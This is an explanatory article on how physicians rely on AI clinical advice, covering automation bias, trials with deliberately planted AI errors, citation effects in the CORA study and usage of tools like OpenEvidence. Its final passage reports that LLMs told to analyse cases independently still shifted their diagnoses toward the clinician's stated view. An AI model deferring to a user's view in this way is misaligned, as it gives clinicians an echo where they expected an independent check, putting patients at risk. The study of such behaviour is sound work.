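# Calibrated reliance on AI recommendations in clinical decisions: whether to follow, how to monitor, what to record

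## What it means to rely on an AI recommendation to the right degree

Calibrated reliance means following an AI system's advice to the degree it deserves in the case at hand. The idea comes from research on automation in fields such as aviation. It now matters in medical practice because physicians ask AI systems about diagnosis and treatment during ordinary clinical work, and the systems answer in fluent, assured prose whether or not they are right.

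Suppose a family doctor asks an AI tool whether to prescribe the blood thinner apixaban to an 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The tool recommends starting 5 mg twice a day and gives reasons, without hedging. But the patient weighs 55 kg, and the dose on the drug's label is half that for someone that old and that light. The same answer would have been right for a 75 kg patient with healthy kidneys, so the doctor can't tell from its wording whether the dose is correct.

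The doctor now has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Whatever she prescribes, she also has to decide what to monitor in the patient (bleeding, kidney function) and for how long, because even a careful check rarely removes all doubt. She then has to decide what to write in the record so that a colleague can later see what she relied on and why. The less sure she is of the answer, the more closely she has to monitor the patient and the more she has to explain in the record.

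Real doctors ask AI tools questions much like hers. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which summarises reporting by NBC News, describes one physician who asked an AI tool whether a dangerously low potassium level was a normal side effect of a medication. Another used it to confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

### The tools and their uncertainty

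Many clinical AI tools return a number such as a percentage risk, a label such as a mammogram category, or an alert. A percentage sometimes accurately reflects the uncertainty, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether patients who score 80% have the disease 80% of the time.

Hundreds of US hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for life-threatening infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, reports the results of a later outside check on 38,455 hospitalizations. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis, but only 12% of its alerts were right. Together these rates imply about 66 sepsis cases in every 1,000 hospitalizations. The alert fires for 22 of those 66 patients and for about 159 of the 934 without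 sepsis, so 22 of 181 alerts, or 12%, are right. Hospitals had used the model routinely without recognising any of this. Sánchez's explanation seems right to the extent that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a rate from a single patient.

Some image classifiers add a map of the regions that mattered for the result. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. A second program, LIME, marked the brain regions behind each classification, and these regions differed from one network to the next. LIME works by fitting a simpler model that approximates the classifier around a single case. A physician who studies its map therefore sees only an estimate of what the classifier used, and that estimate may be poor.

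An advantage of scores and classifiers is that they have a narrow job and can be tested on it. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts them with large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that produce text, and warns that the reliability of LLMs may vary between clinical contexts. US law also separates the tools to some extent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note on new federal guidance, explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images.

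An LLM such as the one behind ChatGPT answers in prose, often without any number, and gives a justification along with its recommendation. The justification can itself do harm. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that a fluent explanation may make advice more credible even when its reasoning is weak. Some of the German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named this effect as a possible source of bias in their own work. The worry is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes physicians defer more. A physician can ask the LLM how sure it is, but the percentage it gives may not reflect how often it is right.

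A retrieval-based LLM fetches documents, then writes an answer that cites them. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes OpenEvidence as this kind of tool. OpenEvidence is the most widely used one in the United States. Physicians can check the citations, and Kassel Galaty, an emergency physician, told NBC News about usually clicking through to the papers.

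A citation supports a prescription only if the paper exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and applies to the patient. A working link shows only that the paper exists. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for physicians, reports that a JAMA editorial said a reference from such AI tools does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or that it fits the patient. Experts who spoke to NBC News also warned of answers that overstate the conclusions of limited studies.

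In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced a feature that rates the quality of the studies behind each answer using GRADE, the method behind most major clinical guidelines. The company says the feature grades the evidence, not the answers. These ratings are useful, but an answer can still misstate what a strong trial found.

Citations alone do not make a tool more accurate than its rivals. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes a comparison, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, in which three general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and another specialised medical tool on all three sets of test questions. A letter in the same journal in September disputed how far the results generalise.

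### Reliance, over-reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answers. A physician on a night shift may distrust a tool and still act on its answer because there is nobody else to ask. Raees and Papangelis (2026) start from this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, because measures of trust in a system are a poor guide to whether people follow it at the right moments.

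Suppose the doctor with the apixaban question accepts the advice to start a blood thinner, which agrees with the guideline she knows, but looks up the dose, which depends on details she may not have typed in. This is calibrated reliance, with different degrees of reliance on two parts of one answer. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, as she would if she prescribed the incorrect 5 mg dose. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice, as she would if she withheld the drug because she dislikes chatbots, leaving the patient unprotected against stroke.

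Experimenters usually detect these errors by asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes that are possible when the two disagree and one of them is right:

| First view | AI advice | Final decision | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first view | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
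| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first view | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of under-reliance) |

An observer cannot infer reliance when a physician's first view agrees with the AI's advice. Nor can an observer infer it when she consults the tool before forming a view, because there is no first view to compare with her final decision.

The labels in the table also depend on knowing who was right, and at the moment of prescribing the physician does not know. Suppose a tool is right 95 times in 100 on some type of question and she has no means of spotting the other five. Following it every time is then about the best she can do, yet an experimenter would score her five wrong acceptances as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis go further and deny that such a user relies appropriately at all, because she merely complies. As a verdict on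 a single decision this seems too strict. As a verdict on a habit it is fair, since a physician who always complies would get no warning if the tool's accuracy fell. The older formulation by the automation researchers Lee and See, which *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* takes up, fits clinical work better: people should calibrate their trust to what a system has demonstrably been able to do. (It is also worth knowing that 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used novices, so the vocabulary rests largely on people without expertise in the task.)

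Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when the doctor prescribes the full dose with the patient's weight on the screen. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a ward team does nothing for a feverish, confused patient because no sepsis alert has fired. The Epic model produced no alert in two out of three sepsis cases.

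Omissions are harder to notice because there is no advice to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as reassurance "AI omission trust". The same thing can happen with prose answers. A clinician who reads the three paragraphs on apixaban can easily fail to order a kidney test if they never mention one.

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen appear to have relied too little on a system that researchers built to analyse calls and alert them to suspected cardiac arrests. Hildt reports that on recorded calls, the system recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomized trial with live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't, and they seem to have tended to neglect the alerts. Nobody studied why. Dispatchers may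 have trusted the system less because it gave no reasons for its alerts. However, a larger share of its alarms than of the dispatchers' were false, and sending an ambulance needlessly makes it unavailable to other patients, so some of the neglect may have been sensible.

Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If a tool assigns 80% confidence to fifty diagnoses and forty are correct, its confidence is calibrated. The same test applies to a physician's own estimates. But calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A program that gave every inpatient in the sepsis study a 6.6% chance of sepsis would have been perfectly calibrated across the group, but it would not have helped physicians identify which patients were at higher risk.

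### Why blanket trust and blanket distrust both fail

Public debate about medical AI tends to focus on whether doctors should believe it. In the autumn of 2026, the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, and a day later the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). A little arithmetic shows why neither side's slogan would be a good rule for the doctor with the apixaban question.

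Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no treatment questions and gets 85 right. A physician who always follows it gets 85 right. One who always ignores it gets whatever she would have got alone, say 75. Now let her override it 20 times. Each override of a wrong answer gains a case and each override of a right answer loses one, so:

final score = AI's score + wrong answers overridden − right answers overridden

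If 12 of her 20 overrides fall on wrong answers, she ends at 85 + 12 − 8 = 89, which beats both the tool and her unaided self. If she overrides 20 answers at random, she will catch about 3 wrong ones and throw away 17 right ones, and she ends at 71, below what she would have managed with no tool. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a similar example that corresponds to an AI right two times in three. People who follow it in two thirds of cases can finish anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending entirely on which cases they override. (With more than two options the gains shrink, because rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee landing on the right one.)

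"Trust it" and "distrust it" are both instructions about how often to follow the tool. The score depends on when.

Results from actual tools show the problem with both general distrust and general trust. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. A general policy of distrust would have given up that gain. A general policy of trust would have meant accepting the sepsis alert. It would also have exposed physicians to the harmful effect of wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below its unaided level when the AI's advice was wrong.

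### How widely clinicians use these tools

On 15 October 2026 JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use an AI platform like OpenEvidence. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed the questions that about 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked OpenEvidence over two and a half years. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians submitted about 270 million queries. Clinical decision-making accounted for 51.9% of queries and diagnosis for 13.9%.

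TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* also reports that the average active user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5, and that by 2026 about 90% of users in a given month returned the next month.

*When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions, depending on specialty, lay outside their own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, probably partly because most of what emergency physicians treat is formally classified under other specialties. Classification explains less of the result for surgeons, about 70% of whose queries concerned non-surgical topics. Physicians have the most to gain from advice on questions outside their field, but they are also least able to recognise a wrong answer there.

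The study measures use, but not whether the answers were correct, changed anyone's treatment or helped patients. Jena himself said that information on the effect on patients is still limited. Three authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. These ties cast little doubt on a count of queries, though they would matter more in a study of benefit.

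Physicians asked about treatment and management in 33.1% of their queries, more than twice as often as they asked about diagnosis. Most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or use questions like those on licensing exams. The tools' reliability in choosing a drug or dose, which the doctor with the apixaban question needs to know, therefore remains largely unmeasured.

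## How physicians respond to correct and incorrect AI advice

Experimenters, unlike the doctor with the apixaban question, know which advice is wrong, often because they planted the errors themselves. They can therefore count how often physicians follow good and bad advice. Results vary between studies. In some, most physicians went along with a wrong answer. In one large study, dermatologists ignored nine in ten of the corrections that would have helped them.

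### Planted errors and trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. They published the trial first as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

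Three physicians, who didn't know which group each response came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the accuracy of the top diagnosis alone were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

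These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If the physicians in that group did as well as their colleagues on the three error-free cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. That assumption may not hold exactly, since a physician who spots one error might read the next recommendation more carefully. The averages also include participants who never looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

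As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the 20 hours of training, so the trial shows only that training did not prevent the effect. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether 73.3% is below what these physicians would have scored alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested warning signals as a further safeguard.

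### Would a wrong colleague do the same damage?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have had the same effect. A consultant's mistaken note or an outdated textbook page might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial can't test this, because ChatGPT was the source of the advice in both groups and only its correctness differed. Calling the result automation bias makes the more specific claim that people defer to a machine in a way they would not defer to a person.

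To separate the two, a trial needs four groups. Physicians would read the same advice, either right or wrong, under a label that attributes it either to an AI system or to a human colleague. The harm done by wrong advice is then the drop in score between right and wrong advice, and the quantity of interest is the difference between two such drops:

extra harm from AI = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

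If this difference between two differences is near zero, Zwaan and her colleagues are right. A fifth group with no advice would show how physicians do alone. The trial would have to be larger than Qazi's, because a difference between two differences is noisier than either one. With equal groups, estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many physicians, or roughly 176 instead of 44, before adding the fifth group.

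Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already used most of this design with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice attached, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but about half the participants believed it came from an AI system, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

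The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either specialty group, but the correctness of the advice made a large difference. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and internists and emergency physicians did 38% better. Among the internists and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists.

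So the objection looks largely correct about the mechanism, although a non-significant difference does not prove equality. The advice in this experiment was also a short diagnostic statement, whereas an LLM can write several fluent paragraphs and answer follow-up questions. None of the studies discussed here repeated the test with LLM prose.

Even if the objection is entirely right, the doctor with the apixaban question would still be as vulnerable to her tool's mistakes as to a colleague's, and she may well ask the tool far more often. Gaube and colleagues add that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show them its answer before they have looked. The objection does change the remedy, because if the problem lies in how physicians take advice in general, teaching them about the peculiarities of AI will have only a limited effect.

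The radiologists in this experiment also rated advice as worse when they thought a machine had produced it, but relied on it just as much. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in 59 nurses and 9 physicians who each accepted or rejected LLM recommendations on 21 cases. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected about 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). They made these errors even though the researchers told them after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and slightly more than half had been wrong. This suggests that a vague feeling of doubt often isn't enough to make someone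 reject an answer, though the pilot was small and its results apply more to nurses than to physicians.

### What citations did in the CORA study

Planted errors give experimenters control but can differ from the mistakes real tools make. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study that used a working tool's own mistakes. The tool, CORA, is a retrieval-based LLM that the researchers built to answer dermatology questions from clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

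For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. She could then keep or change her first answer. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% between their first and final answers. Thirty-seven of the physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. The number of correct answers rose from 521 to 608, as the physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to incorrect ones.

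An overall score like this mixes two different skills, accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. Chanda and colleagues therefore report two measures, each restricted to cases in which exactly one party was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician adopted CORA's correct answer, out of all those in which she was wrong and CORA was right: 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
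- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the physician kept her correct answer, out of all those in which she was right and CORA was wrong: 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

A physician who always follows the tool scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. The physicians in the study did better than either because they could partly tell good advice from bad. They switched in 64% of the cases where switching helped and in 35% of those where it hurt.

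The two percentages are almost equal, but the physicians had 171 chances to gain a right answer from the advice and only 48 to lose one, so they missed 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers to wrong advice. CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (the 171 above plus 473 in which both were right), so a physician who always copied its answers would have reached 87.5%, five points above what the physicians managed. A physician who always knew when to follow it would have reached 94%. In this study, physicians lost more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. We can't tell from these counts whether relying too little also did more harm to patients, because a missed rash and a missed melanoma each count as one error.

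Physicians lost 23 of their 521 right first answers, or 4.4%. People can easily mistake these losses for the failures in the second measure, which covers only the 48 occasions when CORA contradicted a right answer. Physicians lost 17 of those 48 answers, or 35%. In the other six losses, they apparently dropped a right answer that CORA had also given. The 4.4% rate is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know how often the tool did damage overall, while the 35% rate is more relevant to a physician who has just seen the tool disagree with her.

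The most important result comes from splitting both measures by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer. Support raised the adoption of correct advice from 34% to 76.9%. It also cut resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 34.8%. The same figures are easier to compare as rates of giving up the first answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong: changed to CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right: gave up her answer |
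|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| No passage supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

The top row shows that once a citation appeared to support CORA's advice, physicians changed their minds nearly as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

Perceived support is a good reason to lean towards an answer. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supporting passage and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Among the disagreements in the top row, it was right in 121 of 144. Even in the bottom row it was right in 50 of 75, and the physicians' caution there left them with 40 right answers, when switching every time would have given them 50. But perceived support can't help physicians spot the cases where the passage fits the topic and the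 answer is wrong.

In the apixaban case, a hurried reader would probably mark a guideline passage as supportive because it recommends the full dose, even if it left out the conditions for the lower dose.

The 34.8% figure is imprecise because it rests on 8 decisions out of 23, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. If two more physicians had held firm, it would be 43%. But the interval for the unsupported cases starts at 79%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

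The direction of cause is less certain, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and the study did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician already half persuaded by an answer may rate its citation more favorably, so the rating could be a result of being persuaded rather than the cause. Chanda and colleagues propose settling the question with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, and that includes a version with no passages. The existing study also lacked a group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain from 70.8% to 82.6% may come from taking a second look.

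### Correct advice that physicians turn down

Warnings about AI in medicine focus on over-reliance, and the natural way to study it is to give physicians wrong advice on purpose. Under-reliance is harder to notice in practice, because when a physician dismisses a correct suggestion and the patient does badly, it looks like an ordinary difficult case.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through the German professional association, to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI system's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers had set the system to misclassify 5 of the 24 lesions and told the dermatologists, correctly, that it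 was about 80% accurate.

When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to a correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Copying the AI in every case would have given them 79%, as the researchers had told them at the start.

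The dermatologists mostly kept their original answers and barely distinguished good advice from bad, so their high resistance was not a sign of good judgment. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%), slightly more often than they gave up a wrong answer for right advice (10%). A finer measure of how far their marks moved towards the advice showed very slightly more movement towards right advice than wrong advice. They passed up 1,245 corrections and lost 82 right answers, a ratio of 15 to 1.

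Part of this probably comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was below 41 for a benign lesion or above 60 for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after seeing a correct warning of cancer had taken the advice seriously, and in a clinic might well have ordered a biopsy, but they would have scored both answers as incorrect. They also showed the AI's rating only as a position on a line, without reasons, which gave experts little basis for changing their minds.

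Other studies of skin lesions suggest that reliance depends heavily on who is being advised and how. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists who were wrong about a possible melanoma switched to the classifier's right answer 46% of the time. With CORA's text and citations, the figure was 64%. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey with a fictitious tool, 50 general practitioners were much more compliant than any of these specialists. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of them rejected a wrong diagnosis. The four tasks differed and were scored differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. They do show that physicians don't share one fixed attitude to AI advice that a single policy could correct.

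Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied decisions closer to those the apixaban doctor faces. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk, then answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they read advice from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then revise the answer. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man play the patient, and the other half saw a Black woman. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

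Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home on daily baby aspirin to return in a week. Keeping either of these answers would have been dangerous, and many physicians did change theirs.

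The study shows that physicians will change a management decision on an LLM's advice, and that this can help. It can't show how much of the improvement the advice caused, because every physician received advice and only the patient's race and sex were randomized. The study also used only one case, in which the model was given a text that described the abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to find it in an image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this advantage mattered, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

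When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, about a year after generating the original advice, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. A physician who had learned from the study's version to trust the tool on chest pain would also have trusted this later version, which sometimes made the same mistake as most of her colleagues.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial by an overlapping team, is usually cited as evidence that physicians fail to use good advice. It randomized 50 physicians to work through complex cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians might have prompted the model poorly, stuck to their first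 impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that impression. They tested none of these explanations, so the trial is consistent with under-reliance but does not demonstrate it. Goh, Bunning and colleagues describe a separate trial on management decisions, in which access to an LLM improved physicians' performance, though physicians with the model did no better than the model alone.

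### Whether experience protects

The best-known test of whether experience protects physicians from bad AI advice predates the current wave of LLM studies. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer (described in Sánchez). Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

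Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the share dropped from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced readers went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop was smaller for more experienced readers, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to practice, because the tool was a sham that was wrong on 30% of the test cases and no patient depended on the readings.

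Later studies disagree on how much experience protects physicians from incorrect AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain-vessel scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience appears to have protected them completely, but the sample is tiny.

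*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, includes eleven studies that looked at how expertise affects clinicians' actions. Four found that experts followed AI recommendations less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship.

Physicians who follow less bad advice may simply be following less advice of any kind. In Küper's study, dermatologists with more years in practice were better at resisting wrong advice but worse at adopting right advice, and those above and below five years' experience did not differ significantly in how much they gained from the AI. Following all advice less protects physicians from a bad tool but reduces the benefit of a good one. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study scored no lower than their juniors when the AI's suggestions were correct, so they probably resisted wrong suggestions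 because they could tell them from correct ones.

Experience may offer less protection when the tool misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten working breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Some readers had apparently taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

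### What vignettes leave out and what clinics have found

Nearly all the evidence on reliance so far comes from written cases, images or videos. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly notes that most randomized trials of LLM diagnosis used static text or structured tasks, where the physician isn't gathering information as the advice arrives. This matters especially for reliance because a vignette contains everything the physician and the tool need. In a clinic, the doctor asking about apixaban decides what to type, and if she leaves out the patient's weight, she gets a wrong answer that no experiment with prepared text would produce.

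Experimenters also set the error rate, usually far higher than it would be in clinical use. In Qazi's flawed-advice group, half the cases contained an error. High rates make effects measurable in small samples, but they could bias the result in either direction. Participants who notice frequent mistakes may grow suspicious, while a physician whose tool has been right for three months may stop checking its advice. Because a vignette ends when the participant answers, it can't show whether a pharmacist would have caught the wrong dose, whether the patient would have been harmed, or how years of assisted work affect a physician's own skill.

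The largest test of an LLM in live primary care took place in Nairobi. OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics there, studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinician's entries during the visit and raises an alert when it detects a possible error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups.

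These figures are encouraging for treatment advice, where vignettes are least informative, but they call for some caution. OpenAI made the model and took part in the evaluation. The reviewers judged care from records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. The reductions are also net figures, like CORA's rise in accuracy, so the tool may have introduced errors that they don't show.

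The strongest randomized-trial evidence on patient outcomes comes from image reading, not LLMs. The Swedish breast-screening trial that found more cancers with AI support has since reported on interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that readers missed. According to Sánchez, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which showed that AI support was no worse on this measure but not that it was better. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from flagging more healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

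A colonoscopy trial with 685 patients showed a similar pattern. Software that marks suspicious tissue during the procedure raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not follow patients long enough to count cancers. In both settings the physician can immediately inspect the spot the tool marks, while advice on a prescription gives the physician nothing as easy to inspect.

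Colonoscopy has also produced the only direct evidence Sánchez found on what happens to physicians' own skill after they start using AI. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they still did without it. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

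## Forming a view first and asking a neutral question

The doctor with the apixaban question can protect herself against a wrong answer before she reads it. She does four things, in this order:

1. Write down her own leading plan and her main doubt about it. One line is enough: "Start apixaban, unsure of the dose at her age."
2. List the patient facts that the answer depends on. For most prescriptions these include kidney function, current drugs, allergies and possible pregnancy. For apixaban she adds age, weight and past bleeding.
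3. Give the tool those facts and ask the question without naming the answer she prefers.
4. Ask what would change the answer.

The written line gives her something to compare with the tool's answer. If the question is outside her field, she may not have a plan, but she can still write down what she would do without the tool, even if that is only to phone a cardiologist.

The list matters because the right dose depends on several facts together, and the tool may have only the ones she types. The US label for apixaban halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the first two.

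The fourth step helps the doctor catch a fact she forgot. If the reply lists weight as a condition, she can check the chart and see that the patient weighs 55 kg. None of the studies discussed here tested this step separately, and the reply may leave out a condition. But checking a condition against the chart is much easier than judging a recommendation as a whole.

### What happens when the model sees the physician's view

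In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a physician's stated view changes a model's answer. They took 61 of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with expert commentary, removed the experts' reasoning, and asked eight LLMs for possible diagnoses and next steps. Some models ran at several settings for how long they reason before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version answered every case 20 times without the experts' diagnoses and next steps and 20 times with them.

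The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the proportion of runs that shared at least three diagnoses with the experts rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the models had the experts' list. The proportion that shared at least three next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Some of this change was useful. The correct diagnosis appeared in the output about 20 percentage points more often when the experts' list was attached. However, the list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it.

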